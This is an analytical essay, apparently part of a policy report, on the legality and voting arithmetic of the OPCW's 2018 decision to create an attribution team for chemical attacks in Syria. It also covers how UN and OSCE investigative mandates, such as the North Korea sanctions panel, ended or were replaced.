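One advantage of a vote is speed. A special session of the Conference must open within 30 days of a valid request. In 2018 the members voted for attribution 29 days after eleven governments had asked for a session, although the IIT did not begin work for another year. An amendment would have taken much longer, because the members cannot meet to consider one until 60 days after they receive the text, and governments then have to ratify it.

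Members can also design the investigation around the attacks they are facing. Anthony (2020), in *Strengthening Global Regimes*, notes that the CWC's negotiators were mainly worried about large stockpiles and wars between states. By 2018 the members faced a government that gassed towns in its own country, an armed group that fired mustard shells, and poisonings of individuals in Malaysia and England. A clause written in 1992 might not have fitted any of these. The 2018 decision covered attackers of any kind in Syria.

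The disadvantage is that members vote when everyone knows who the suspect is. Some members, including India, would have preferred to wait for the regular session in November, which would have left more time to seek consensus. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, called the IIT a step in the right direction that also did political harm.

### How the voting rule helped

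Under the Conference's two-thirds rule, which ignores abstentions, the IIT's supporters needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. They got 82, or 77 percent, so the decision would still have passed if eleven supporters had voted against it.

The JIM would have been renewed under the same rule. The renewal drafts of 24 October and 16 November 2017 each got 11 of the 13 votes cast, or 85 percent, and Japan's draft of 17 November got 12 of 14, or 86 percent. Russia vetoed all three. Supporters of attribution proposed the IIT to get around Russia's veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*.

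The table applies other voting rules to the IIT vote, in which 82 members voted in favour, 24 voted against and 26 abstained. Some governments might have voted differently under a different rule.

| Rule | What the decision would have needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of those voting (the Conference's rule) | 71 of 106 | Passes |
| The same, with a veto for the Security Council's permanent members | 71 of 106, with no permanent member against | Fails, because China and Russia voted against |
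| Two-thirds, counting abstentions | 88 of 132 | Fails by 6 votes |
| Two-thirds of all members (the Executive Council's rule) | 129 of 193 | Fails by 47 votes |
| Treaty amendment | 97 of 193, with nobody against | Fails by 15 votes, with 24 against |

The negotiators chose the Conference's rule with some care. The Italian research institute IAI described the talks on it, which were still going on in 1991, as long and laborious. Ralf Trapp and Cheng Tang, who both advised delegations during the negotiations, argue in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021) that the lack of a veto was deliberate and that it prevents a few privileged states from blocking a majority that wants to make a violator comply.

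Russia complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That is true, but 61 of them did not vote, and Russia was counting their absence as opposition. Russia had accepted the voting rule when it joined the treaty.

Still, the rule can let a small group decide for everyone. The Conference needs 97 members for a quorum, but they don't have to vote. If 97 attended and 67 abstained, 20 of the remaining 30 votes would be enough to create an attribution body. To stop a decision, opponents therefore have to vote against it. In 2021 Laos abstained on the OPCW's annual report and explained that it meant to reject the paragraphs about the IIT, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's (2021) summary of that year's Conference. The abstention had no effect on the result.

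Several governments want the Conference to decide only by consensus. Pakistan's ambassador argued in 2021 that voting without consensus produces "politicization and hollow grandstanding". Consensus makes a decision harder to dismiss, but requiring it would give every member a veto, including any member under suspicion.

The voting rule also protects the IIT from repeal, because its opponents would need two votes for every one in its defence. With 193 members, any 65 that vote together can keep the IIT open, since the other 128 would be too few to outvote them two to one. The opponents have never come close to that margin. In November 2018 China and Russia proposed a working group to review the plans for carrying out the June decision. Even this milder proposal got only 30 votes, with 82 against and 31 abstentions, as McLeish records.

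### The treaty provisions behind the decision

No provision of the CWC expressly requires the OPCW to name whoever used a chemical weapon. In its 2018 decision, the OPCW instead cited several provisions that together might give it the authority to do so. The table lists these provisions and some nearby paragraphs relevant to the dispute.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article VIII, paragraph 19 | The Conference considers any question within the treaty's scope, including the powers of the Council and Secretariat, and may take decisions |
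| Article VIII, paragraph 20 | The Conference oversees the treaty's implementation, promotes its purpose and reviews compliance |
| Article VIII, paragraphs 35 and 36 | The Council considers cases of non-compliance, can ask a state to correct them, and takes grave and urgent cases to the UN |
| Article VIII, paragraph 37 | The Secretariat carries out verification, and any functions that the Conference or Council delegates to it |
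| Article VIII, paragraphs 38 and 39 | The Secretariat gives technical help and negotiates verification agreements with members |
| Article VIII, paragraph 40 | The Secretariat tells the Council about doubts over compliance that it found during verification and could not resolve with the state concerned |
| Article XII | The Conference takes the measures needed to correct violations, and takes grave cases to the UN |
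| Verification Annex, Part XI, paragraph 26 | Inspectors who investigate an alleged attack report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (Part XI) lets inspectors enter any area that an attack could have affected, visit hospitals and refugee camps, take samples and interview witnesses. Paragraph 26 comes closest to attribution. It requires inspectors to report anything they learn that might reveal where the weapons came from, for example from impurities in a sample. This requirement is as binding as the rest of the treaty, because the annexes have the same legal status as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

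The 2018 decision was clearly written with this paragraph in mind. It told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This wording presents attribution as an extension of a task the OPCW already had.

But the paragraph is narrower than the decision. It requires inspectors to report information they happen to collect, but not to search for the attacker. Knowing where a weapon came from also does not show who used it. The JIM, for example, matched the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile but still had to establish who had released it.

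Paragraph 26 also applies only to investigations that begin under Article IX or X. In practice, a member must have demanded a challenge inspection or, as the victim of an attack, asked for assistance. The Director-General instead set up the FFM by agreement with Syria. Because the IIT builds on the FFM's findings, paragraph 26 is better read as evidence of what the negotiators were willing to accept than as a direct source of the IIT's authority.

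The opponents could cite another paragraph of Part XI, which requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General if an attack takes place in territory that no member controls. Rebels held both Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, so one could argue that the drafters expected the UN to lead in such cases. However, the paragraph does not forbid the OPCW to investigate, and the 2018 decision has the Secretariat send its reports to the Secretary-General.

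### The argument that attribution needed an amendment

After the vote, Russia's delegate Kalamanov said that adding attribution "can only be done by introducing amendments to the Convention". On this view, the members had given the OPCW a new power and themselves new obligations, and a majority cannot impose these on a state that never agreed to them.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all members and no votes against. It binds all members once every state that voted for it has ratified it. A single state can therefore block an amendment. If Russia was right that attribution required one, Syria, the government under suspicion, could have vetoed the creation of its own investigator in 2018. That would be a bad outcome, but it does not show that Russia was wrong. States often accept strict amendment rules because they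 do not want others to change their obligations without their consent.

Ecuador, which voted neither for nor against, said any decision that might imply amending the treaty should be made by consensus. India objected that the decision would upset a "finely crafted balance" by giving new powers to the Secretariat and its Director-General. Cuba said the OPCW was meant to be purely technical. Venezuela warned that the same group of countries might go on to give other organisations an attribution role.

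The lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili makes the most detailed case against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020). The paper starts from a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice. The World Health Organization had asked the court whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons. The court refused to answer because the question was outside the organisation's work, and it held that a properly conducted vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. So the 82 votes do not settle whether the OPCW's members were entitled to create the IIT.

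Orakhelashvili concedes that attribution might fall within the OPCW's overall tasks, which the treaty defines broadly. But he argues that no organ of the OPCW has the power to assign it to the Secretariat. In his view, verification checks whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, while attribution establishes what it did in a war. A finding that a state used sarin also assumes that it possessed undeclared sarin, which verification should have established first.

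He reads the Secretariat's role as mainly assistance. When it has doubts about compliance, it has to take them to the Council, where governments judge them. He thinks the Conference could arguably have set up its own attribution body, because Article VIII lets it create subsidiary organs. Instead it gave the work to the Secretariat, with what he calls a "blank cheque" and no clear means of control. If a majority of members thought a finding was wrong, they could not reject it without reaching two-thirds.

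He concludes that the decision was beyond the organisation's powers (*ultra vires*) and that members do not have to recognise the IIT's work. Members must assist the Secretariat, but if the IIT was unlawful, Assad's government could argue that it had no duty to let the team in.

Members might also dispute their share of the cost. Russia complained that the OPCW had raised its budget by €4 million to fund attribution. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote. The OPCW has the stronger legal case, because the International Court of Justice said in its 1962 opinion on the UN's expenses that a cost can still count as an organisation's expense even if the wrong organ approved the activity.

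### The reply from general competence and implied powers

Supporters of the decision argue that the Conference cannot use its powers sensibly after a chemical attack without knowing who was responsible. It must review compliance with the whole Chemical Weapons Convention, including Article I, which bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their possession. Under *Article XII*, it can suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a violation, and can recommend collective measures if prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose.

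This argument relies on the doctrine of implied powers, under which an international organisation has the powers its treaty lists and also those it needs to carry out its duties. The International Court of Justice used the doctrine in 1949 to hold that the UN could claim compensation for the killing of its staff, although the Charter did not mention such claims. In 1954 it held that the General Assembly could create a tribunal for staff disputes. In its 1962 opinion, the court accepted peacekeeping operations, which the Charter doesn't mention either. It added that UN action appropriate to one of the organisation's stated purposes should be presumed to be within its powers.

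Orakhelashvili accepts that organisations can do things their treaties do not mention, but only if the new task is of the same kind as those the treaty assigns. He points out that the UN could not have functioned without a way to settle disputes with its staff. Attribution looks less essential, since the OPCW had worked without it for two decades. But a power can be necessary even if nobody has needed it before, and the need for attribution became pressing only when the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission began confirming attacks in Syria in 2014.

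The nuclear weapons case is the opponents' best precedent. The court reasoned that the World Health Organization could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was lawful. Opponents could similarly argue that the OPCW can confirm a chlorine attack and treat its victims without finding out who was responsible. But the OPCW also has to decide whether its members are complying with a ban on chemical weapons, and that depends very much on who released the chlorine.

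The FFM offers a more recent precedent. According to Trapp and Tang, the Director-General created it under his general authority, and the Council endorsed it afterwards. Ahmet Üzümcü, who held the post at the time, writes in the foreword to their paper that the treaty did not specifically foresee the FFM but that the mission was in line with the treaty's purpose. If every investigation the treaty doesn't describe required an amendment, the FFM would have been unlawful too, yet Russia voted in 2015 to build the JIM on its findings.

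The comparison is imperfect because Syria agreed to the FFM but opposed the IIT from the start. Under the treaty, the Secretariat may negotiate verification agreements with members, so the FFM had some basis in the text that the IIT lacked.

Legal opinion is divided, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Trapp and Tang consider the decision valid unless a state challenges it through the dispute procedure in Article XIV, because the members followed the treaty's rules. This does not fully address Orakhelashvili's objection that following the voting rules is not enough. Trapp and Tang also want the OPCW to commission a legal study before it creates a general attribution body, which suggests that they see open questions beyond Syria. Sossai's *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria* (2019) examines the legal basis for reading the treaty as allowing the OPCW to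 identify attackers in Syria and elsewhere.

The dispute continued after the Assad government, which the IIT was created to investigate, fell. Russia's UN ambassador has since told the Security Council that the OPCW's good relations with the new authorities did not make the IIT legitimate (Nebenzia, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*).

### Which claims hold up

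Verification covers the use of chemical weapons, not only their possession. The Verification Annex contains the rules for investigating alleged attacks, including the duty to report on where the weapons came from. The negotiators evidently regarded these investigations as part of verification.

Orakhelashvili also argues that the 2018 decision sends questions of compliance back to the Secretariat when they should go to the Council. But the decision requires the Secretariat to report to the Council, and it restates the Council's duty to consider cases of non-compliance. Members followed this process in the Ltamenah case, where the IIT reported, the Council made demands, and the Conference imposed the suspension. He adds that the OPCW never thought attribution essential during decades of chemical attacks, such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

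The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a good answer to the claim that the Conference could not give the work to the Secretariat. Article VIII, paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. Orakhelashvili quotes this clause but gives it little weight. The 2018 decision cites paragraph 37 only for the Secretariat's verification duties and omits the words on delegation, which would have supported it better.

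The Conference can delegate only the powers it has. But it can review compliance and punish violations, so it can presumably ask the Secretariat to establish the facts. Giving the Secretariat this job also favors independence, because its staff are barred from taking instructions from governments. A subsidiary organ made up of member states would have had a clearer basis in the treaty text but would probably have been less independent.

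Russia's claim that the decision creates new obligations for members is mostly wrong. The decision instructs the Secretariat and sets no new rules for how members must behave. Members must fund and assist the work, but they had already agreed to fund the OPCW and assist the Secretariat.

India's objection is the most serious. Under paragraph 40, the Secretariat reports "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties", which suggests that the drafters expected governments to draw the conclusions. An IIT report that names the Syrian Arab Air Force goes well beyond reporting doubts. The IIT has argued that its "reasonable grounds" standard is consistent with paragraph 40, and it leaves the formal finding of non-compliance to governments. Yet if a state's air force dropped sarin, the state has almost certainly broken the treaty, so the Secretariat has already answered the most important question before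 governments decide.

The decision was probably lawful. The Conference's own power to investigate who broke the treaty is well supported by the text. Its choice to have the Secretariat name the attacker is easier to dispute, but the delegation clause gives that choice a reasonable basis.

Later practice has not settled the matter. Under the general law of treaties, what members do is an authoritative guide to a treaty's meaning only if it shows that they agree on that meaning. The members have funded the IIT and acted on its findings, but Russia and others have kept objecting.

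### What a clearer text would have settled

An explicit attribution clause would have ended the argument about amendment and made Syria's duty to cooperate harder to dispute. It could also have settled how far the investigators should go. Anthony calls the language of the 2018 mandate vague, and the IIT had to work out what "perpetrators" meant. In English the word can mean people guilty of a crime or those who carried out an act. Since the IIT could not establish criminal guilt, and the members had wanted it to continue the JIM's work, it defined perpetrators as everyone directly or indirectly involved in using the weapons. This was a sensible reading, but the accused might reasonably object to investigators defining their own task.

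Clearer treaty text could also have given an accused state the right to respond before publication, and set out what happens if members think a finding is wrong. The Conference can reject a finding only by the usual two-thirds majority, and otherwise the report stands. This default protects investigators from political pressure, but members might have accepted it more readily if the treaty had offered another way to correct mistakes, such as a review by independent experts.

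The negotiators had already agreed that inspectors must report on where the weapons came from. One more sentence could have told inspectors to look for those responsible and state their conclusions, though some governments might not have accepted it in 1992.

More detailed text could also have made the problem worse. If the drafters had put an attribution power in Part XI and changed nothing else, it would have applied only after a member had made a request under Article IX or X. Trapp and Tang note that no member requested a challenge inspection even when reports of new chemical attacks in Syria became urgent in 2014. The power might therefore never have been used in Syria, and opponents could then have argued that the members had already decided when attribution was allowed. The general wording of Article VIII led to a legal dispute at the OPCW, but it also allowed the members to act when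 nobody used the formal procedure.

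## What happened to other investigations that needed renewal

Russia ended the JIM at only its second renewal. Between 2021 and 2024, five more international bodies that investigated or monitored violations closed when their mandates expired. Russia vetoed the renewal of two and blocked the consensus that a third needed. A fourth lost a majority vote, and the fifth closed because its host government wanted it to. This record suggests that an end date is a risky concession in a negotiation, and not only for investigations of the Syrian war.

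### The panels on Mali and North Korea

The Security Council attaches small panels of experts to many of its sanctions. The experts find out who is breaking the sanctions and name the governments, companies and ships involved, so their work is close to attribution. Their mandates usually last about a year.

In 2017, at the request of Mali's government, the Council imposed sanctions on people who obstructed a peace agreement there. By August 2023, the country had a military government, mercenaries from the Russian company Wagner were fighting there, and UN peacekeepers were leaving. France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing the sanctions and the panel for another year. On 30 August, 13 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft, according to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure*.

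Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said the text ignored Mali's wishes. Mali's government had asked the Council to lift the sanctions, but Russia's own draft would have kept them for a final year and dissolved only the panel, so Russia seems to have objected more to the panel than to the sanctions. The US delegate said Russia wanted to suppress the truth about Wagner. Only Russia voted for its draft. Japan voted against it and the other 13 members abstained, including China, whose delegate liked the draft but had no instructions. Mozambique, speaking also for Gabon and Ghana, said the three had considered Mali's request and still thought the sanctions should continue.

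The sanctions had an end date too, so the veto ended them along with the panel. The panel had tracked abuses by armed groups and Malian security forces, and four weeks before the vote it reported a pattern of sexual violence in the conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023). The US delegate said that once the peacekeepers left, no other UN body would monitor human rights abuses in the country.

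The Council created the panel on North Korea in 2009 and renewed it unanimously for 14 years. In March 2024 members postponed the vote by six days to keep negotiating, but apparently could not agree on a new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, again with 13 votes in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April.

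Russia's delegate called the panel a weapon of the West that relied on biased information, newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American delegate said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations during the previous year. By then North Korea was supplying Russia with munitions and missiles for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught on it.

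Russia had also proposed a one-year limit on all sanctions on North Korea as part of the panel's renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The sanctions have no end date, so the reverse veto protected them. The other members made concessions. Malta's delegate said the draft linked the renewal to a wider discussion of sanctions and made the panel's midterm report confidential. But they would not risk the sanctions to save the panel. When an investigation needs renewal but the obligations it monitors are permanent, a state can threaten to block the renewal in order to weaken the obligations.

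Losing the panel mattered less inside the UN than outside it. In 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), the panel's coordinator from 2021 to 2023 says the Council's sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations on implementing sanctions since 2017. But banks and insurers used the company names, ships and account details in the panel's reports to cut off sanctions breakers. The reports were also the only way for most governments to learn in detail what the sanctions required of them.

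### Yemen and Iraq

No state has a veto in the UN Human Rights Council, whose 47 member governments decide by simple majority. In 2017 the Council created a group of experts to investigate abuses by all sides in Yemen's civil war, including the military coalition led by Saudi Arabia. On 7 October 2021 the Council rejected a Dutch-led proposal to extend the group's mandate for two years, by 21 votes to 18 with 7 abstentions. Ukraine did not vote. The proposal was the first draft resolution the Council had rejected since its founding in 2006, according to the news report *UN rights council drops Yemen abuses probe*.

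The Arab Group argued that renewal would encourage the Houthi rebels to continue their coup and defy the Security Council, according to HRITC's *The Human Rights Council rejects a draft resolution to extend the mandate*. Campaigners blamed the vote on lobbying. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Why the UN General Assembly should end impunity in Yemen* (2021) reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which the experts were investigating, put sustained pressure on Council members.

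Civilian casualties rose after the experts left. ICTJ reported that the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, counted 823 civilians killed or injured in the four months before the monitoring ended and 1,535 in the four months after. Casualties from air strikes, which only the coalition's side carried out on any scale, rose 39-fold. The aid organisation blamed the loss of the experts. That may be part of the explanation, but wars intensify for many reasons, and the experts had not stopped the air strikes while they were there.

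The end date probably mattered less here than in the Security Council. Even if the group had had a standing mandate, the same vote of 21 to 18 could have closed it. Someone would have had to propose closing a war crimes inquiry and defend that publicly, which might have deterred a few of the 21, but a standing body has little protection if a simple majority can close it. Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, closing it would have taken 26 of the 39 votes cast.

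UNITAD, a UN team that collected evidence in Iraq of Islamic State crimes, faced neither a hostile permanent member nor a hostile majority. The Security Council created it in September 2017 for two years and then renewed it annually, each time unanimously and at Iraq's request.

The death penalty caused the trouble. Iraq had not made war crimes or genocide offences under its own law, so its prosecutors charged suspects with terrorism, which could carry the death penalty. Following UN practice, UNITAD did not share evidence for use in such cases, so it was withholding evidence from the government it was there to help. France and the United Kingdom, among others, supported the restriction, while China and Russia said the death penalty was a matter for Iraq to decide.

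In September 2023 Iraq asked for one last year "without the possibility of extension", and to be given all the evidence. The Council renewed the mandate until 17 September 2024 "only", according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNITAD)* (2024). By then the team had collected 40 terabytes of material and supported proceedings in 20 other countries or territories, leading to 15 convictions. According to the United Nations, its head warned the Council that the team would probably not finish every line of inquiry and that an abrupt ending would be a loss for everyone. Iraq kept the original evidence and the UN Secretariat took a copy, according to UN News' *UN investigative team hands over key ISIL crime data to Iraq* (2024). But in early 2024 the Secretariat could not promise that it had enough money to store its copy well enough for future trials.

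With a standing mandate, UNITAD would still have had to leave Baghdad when Iraq wanted it out, but it could have gone on analysing its evidence elsewhere, as the IIT did when Assad would not let it into Syria.

### The OSCE's two ways of monitoring Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its 57 states, including Russia and Ukraine, had two ways of examining the same conflict, only one of which needed a consensus every year.

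The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission began work in Ukraine in March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. It grew to nearly 1,000 people, and its mandate needed renewal each year, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The mission reported on ceasefire violations and conditions for civilians but generally did not say who had fired. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Russia refused to join a consensus to extend the mandate for another year and demanded that the mission close (Liechtenstein, 2022, *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine*). After four weeks of looking for an alternative, the OSCE (2022) announced that it would close the mission.

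The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, agreed in 1991, lets a group of states start a short expert inquiry without consensus. Each inquiry is new, so there is nothing to renew. Under the paragraph that states have used most over Ukraine, they ask the OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, to find out whether a country would invite a mission of experts. For a particularly serious threat, ten states together can send experts without the country's consent. In July 2022, 38 states did this to Russia over repression inside the country.

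The 2025 inquiry took only nine weeks from request to report. On 24 July, after consulting Ukraine, 41 states invoked the procedure over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war. Ukraine then chose three experts from a list, according to the OSCE. ODIHR records that Hervé Ascensio, Veronika Bílková and Mark Klamberg presented their report to the OSCE's members on 25 September. An earlier mission had reported on the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. By the time of another invocation in May 2026, states had used this procedure five times over Russia's war, according to the UK government's *Joint statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026).

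The procedure that one state could block therefore stopped, while the other continued in the same organisation during the same war. The comparison is imperfect. The war had made most of the monitoring mission's work impossible before the mandate expired, and the OSCE had begun evacuating its staff in early March. Three experts working for a few weeks also cannot replace hundreds of observers on the ground. And Ukraine chose the people who investigated what Russia had done to Ukrainians, so Russia can dismiss their findings more easily than those of permanent staff whom neither side had picked.

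### How often renewal fails

Looking only at bodies that ended makes renewal seem more dangerous than it is. A count of their terms shows that most of these bodies had been renewed several times before they ended. Votes are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Body | Who could block a renewal | Renewals won | Last vote on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIM | Any permanent member | 1 | 12–2–1, vetoed (2017) |
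| Yemen experts | Half of those voting | 3 | 18–21–7 (2021) |
| OSCE monitoring mission | Any of 57 states | At least 7 | No consensus (2022) |
| Mali panel | Any permanent member | 5 | 13–1–1, vetoed (2023) |
| North Korea panel | Any permanent member | 14 | 13–1–1, vetoed (2024) |
| UNITAD | Any permanent member; in practice also Iraq | 5 | Unanimous for a final year (2023) |

The bodies in the table had about 35 renewals and six endings, or one ending for every seven times renewal came up. The real failure rate must be lower, because the table includes only bodies that ended.

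The Human Rights Council's renewals are a fairer sample. The Council rejected no draft resolution between 2006 and October 2021, so every renewal of an investigation that came to a vote in that period passed. In August 2011, Russia and China voted against creating the Council's commission of inquiry on Syria, but they could not veto it. The Council then renewed the commission year after year, and it outlasted both the JIM and the Assad government.

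Assad's government had few allies on the Human Rights Council and little to offer them, while Saudi Arabia had money and allies, and a reason to use them. Where no state has a veto, a renewable investigation can last a long time against a weak and isolated government, but it is much less secure against a state that other governments need. This is a worry for an AI agreement because the states most likely to be investigated would include some of the richest and most powerful.

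Even in the Security Council, criticism of Russia does not automatically bring a veto. Armed Groups and International Law's *The Wagner Group and UN sanctions* (2025) examines how UN panels monitored Wagner's activities in Mali, Libya, the Central African Republic and the Darfur region of Sudan. Russia ended only the panel on Mali, and the Council was still renewing the other three in 2025. Mali's government wanted the sanctions lifted, which gave Russia a respectable reason for its veto and may explain why it treated that panel differently.

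Counting votes also misses investigations that end without a vote. In 2023 the Human Rights Council's experts on Ethiopia lost their mandate because no government proposed extending it. An end date lets supporters abandon an inquiry without voting against it.

Even an investigation with a 95 percent chance of winning each annual renewal would have only about a 60 percent chance of winning ten in a row (0.95^10). The risk also probably changes from year to year. The North Korea panel won 14 renewals and failed after it began reporting on Russia, and the JIM failed after Khan Shaykhun. The JIM's end was therefore unusual for a renewal, but fairly typical for investigators who accuse a state that can block them, or a close ally of such a state.

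### Whether renewal changes what investigators write

An end date might do harm even if nobody uses it to end the investigation. Investigators who will soon need a government's vote for renewal could leave that government out of their report. The North Korea panel's 2018 midterm report comes closest to showing this.

The report, which the panel gave to the sanctions committee that August, included evidence that Russians had broken the sanctions. According to a diplomat quoted by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Russia blocked publication at the end of the month because it disagreed with a finding that North Korea had exceeded its annual limit on oil imports. The panel then amended the report. The same diplomat said that several paragraphs on the Russian oil trade had been removed at Moscow's urging.

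Haley, the US ambassador, raised the matter on 17 September at the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018). She said the evidence of Russian violations was missing from the public part of the report, that Russia had apparently threatened to prevent the report's release, and that the panel had given in. The United States therefore blocked the amended version. Sweden's ambassador said it was never acceptable for governments to try to influence the panel's findings, and Poland's said established facts should not be negotiable.

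Nebenzia answered that the committee's rules allowed governments to comment on drafts, that the first version had left out Russia's replies, and that the whole panel, including the American expert, had signed the new one. He denied that anyone had deleted a passage on violations by a Russian company, saying it was still in the report, in a confidential annex. This largely confirms Haley's complaint, since moving a finding there keeps it from the public. Nebenzia was more justified in saying that the United States was now holding up publication. At the end of October, the members still had not agreed to publish the report, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2018).

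The case is good evidence that a government under investigation got experts to change a report, but weak evidence that renewal was the reason. Haley accused Russia of threatening to block the report and did not mention the panel's mandate. The Council had renewed that mandate unanimously in March, until 24 April 2019, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2018), so the next vote was seven months away. The experts may have had renewal in mind, but nobody at the meeting needed to mention it, because Russia already had a more direct way to apply pressure.

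The panel's former coordinator explains in 38 North that it could publish nothing without consensus among its experts, and that the Russian and Chinese experts used this rule to remove findings their governments disliked. Governments became less willing to share intelligence once they saw that the panel could not use the best of it. A panel with a standing mandate and the same consensus rule would have had the same problem, so drafters who want candid reports should probably give more attention to who must approve the text than to when the mandate ends.

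Several bodies published damaging findings shortly before a vote. The JIM blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack three weeks before its mandate ran out. The Mali panel published its last report in the same month that Russia ended the panel. The North Korea panel wrote about Russian violations in its final year.

These examples cannot settle the question, because bold investigators are the ones whose mandates end publicly. If others kept quiet and won renewal, they would leave little trace. Comparing how much different panels wrote about Wagner would not prove much either, since the Council tailors each panel's mandate to the country. A better test would compare the same panel's drafts with its published reports, both when a renewal was near and when it was far off, but the UN does not usually publish the drafts.

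### What replaced them

Supporters of an investigation that has ended can sometimes rebuild it where the veto does not apply. In Syria's case, they started before the JIM closed. The General Assembly created the IIIM in December 2016 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions, and set no end date. Russia said the Assembly had exceeded its powers, but it could not veto the resolution.

The IIIM took over only part of the JIM's role. Much of its evidence has to stay confidential, so it does not publish reports for governments on which side carried out an attack. No one did that job until the OPCW created the IIT. However, the IIIM did not have to ask the Security Council for more time, so it could keep collecting evidence through the years when no court could try a senior Syrian official.

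Campaigners wanted the Assembly to step in for Yemen too. Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Groups Demand Urgent UN Action Against Impunity* (2021), published two months after the Human Rights Council's vote, sets out their case. The Assembly did not create a similar body. Supporters of a lost mandate have to build a new majority, and in Yemen's case they faced the same lobbying that had just defeated them.

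In October 2024, six months after the North Korea panel closed, eleven governments that had supported it set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN, according to the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025). The members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and four EU states (France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands). The team's steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025. The team reported on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia that spring, and on its cyber operations and IT workers in October 2025.

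UN members had until 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money in their countries. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, published in September 2026, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It also reports that North Koreans are making military drones in Russian factories, and that the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise workers. A Russian expert on the old panel could have kept these findings out of its reports.

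In the team's early days, 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) warned that member governments might go easy on China and Russia to protect trade or talks on a ceasefire in Ukraine. The 2026 report eases that worry because it has long chapters on both countries.

No member of the team has an incentive to question its conclusions. According to the same 38 North article, the Russian and Chinese experts were often obstructive, but they tested the panel's work, and findings they had accepted carried more weight. The team relies on its members' information and on open sources. It says it has high confidence in its findings but cannot verify everything reported by the media sources it cites. Its upper estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lower one.

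The team also lacks the UN's authority. North Korea dismissed it as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). Whether neutral governments will help matters more. 38 North expected most of them to ignore the team's requests, because cooperating costs money and means siding with the West, but thought multinational companies would be more receptive. The team has tried to win governments over by warning 35 countries before it published its 2026 report and by printing replies that contained new information. Lacking UN authority may matter less than it seems to, since the former coordinator says that neither sanctions breakers nor the states helping them ever gave the UN panel a useful answer. But companies named in a UN report had little prospect of suing the people who wrote it, and he warned that a body outside the UN would need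 expensive lawyers.

The team's findings have had some effect. In late October 2026 its eleven members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But a human rights group in Seoul alleged that North Korea's banned coal exports have recovered since UN monitoring ended, through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the panel is unlikely to be the only cause, because neither country had shown much interest in enforcing the sanctions while the panel existed. The team estimates that about 98 percent of the overseas workers are also in China and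 Russia, neither of which belongs to the team.

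## How states press an investigation that has no expiry date

The IIT has never faced a renewal vote, so its opponents have tried other ways to stop or weaken it. Russia and its allies tried to defeat the OPCW's budget. Assad's government kept the team out of Syria, and Russia has spent years attacking the OPCW's work on the Douma attack. The team survived all of this, but by late 2026 the biggest threat to its work came from the United States, which had helped create the team but had not paid its full dues to the OPCW.

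### The budget as a hidden renewal

The IIT's mandate lets it work indefinitely, but the OPCW's members still have to vote to fund it. The Conference adopts the budget under the same two-thirds rule it used to create the team.

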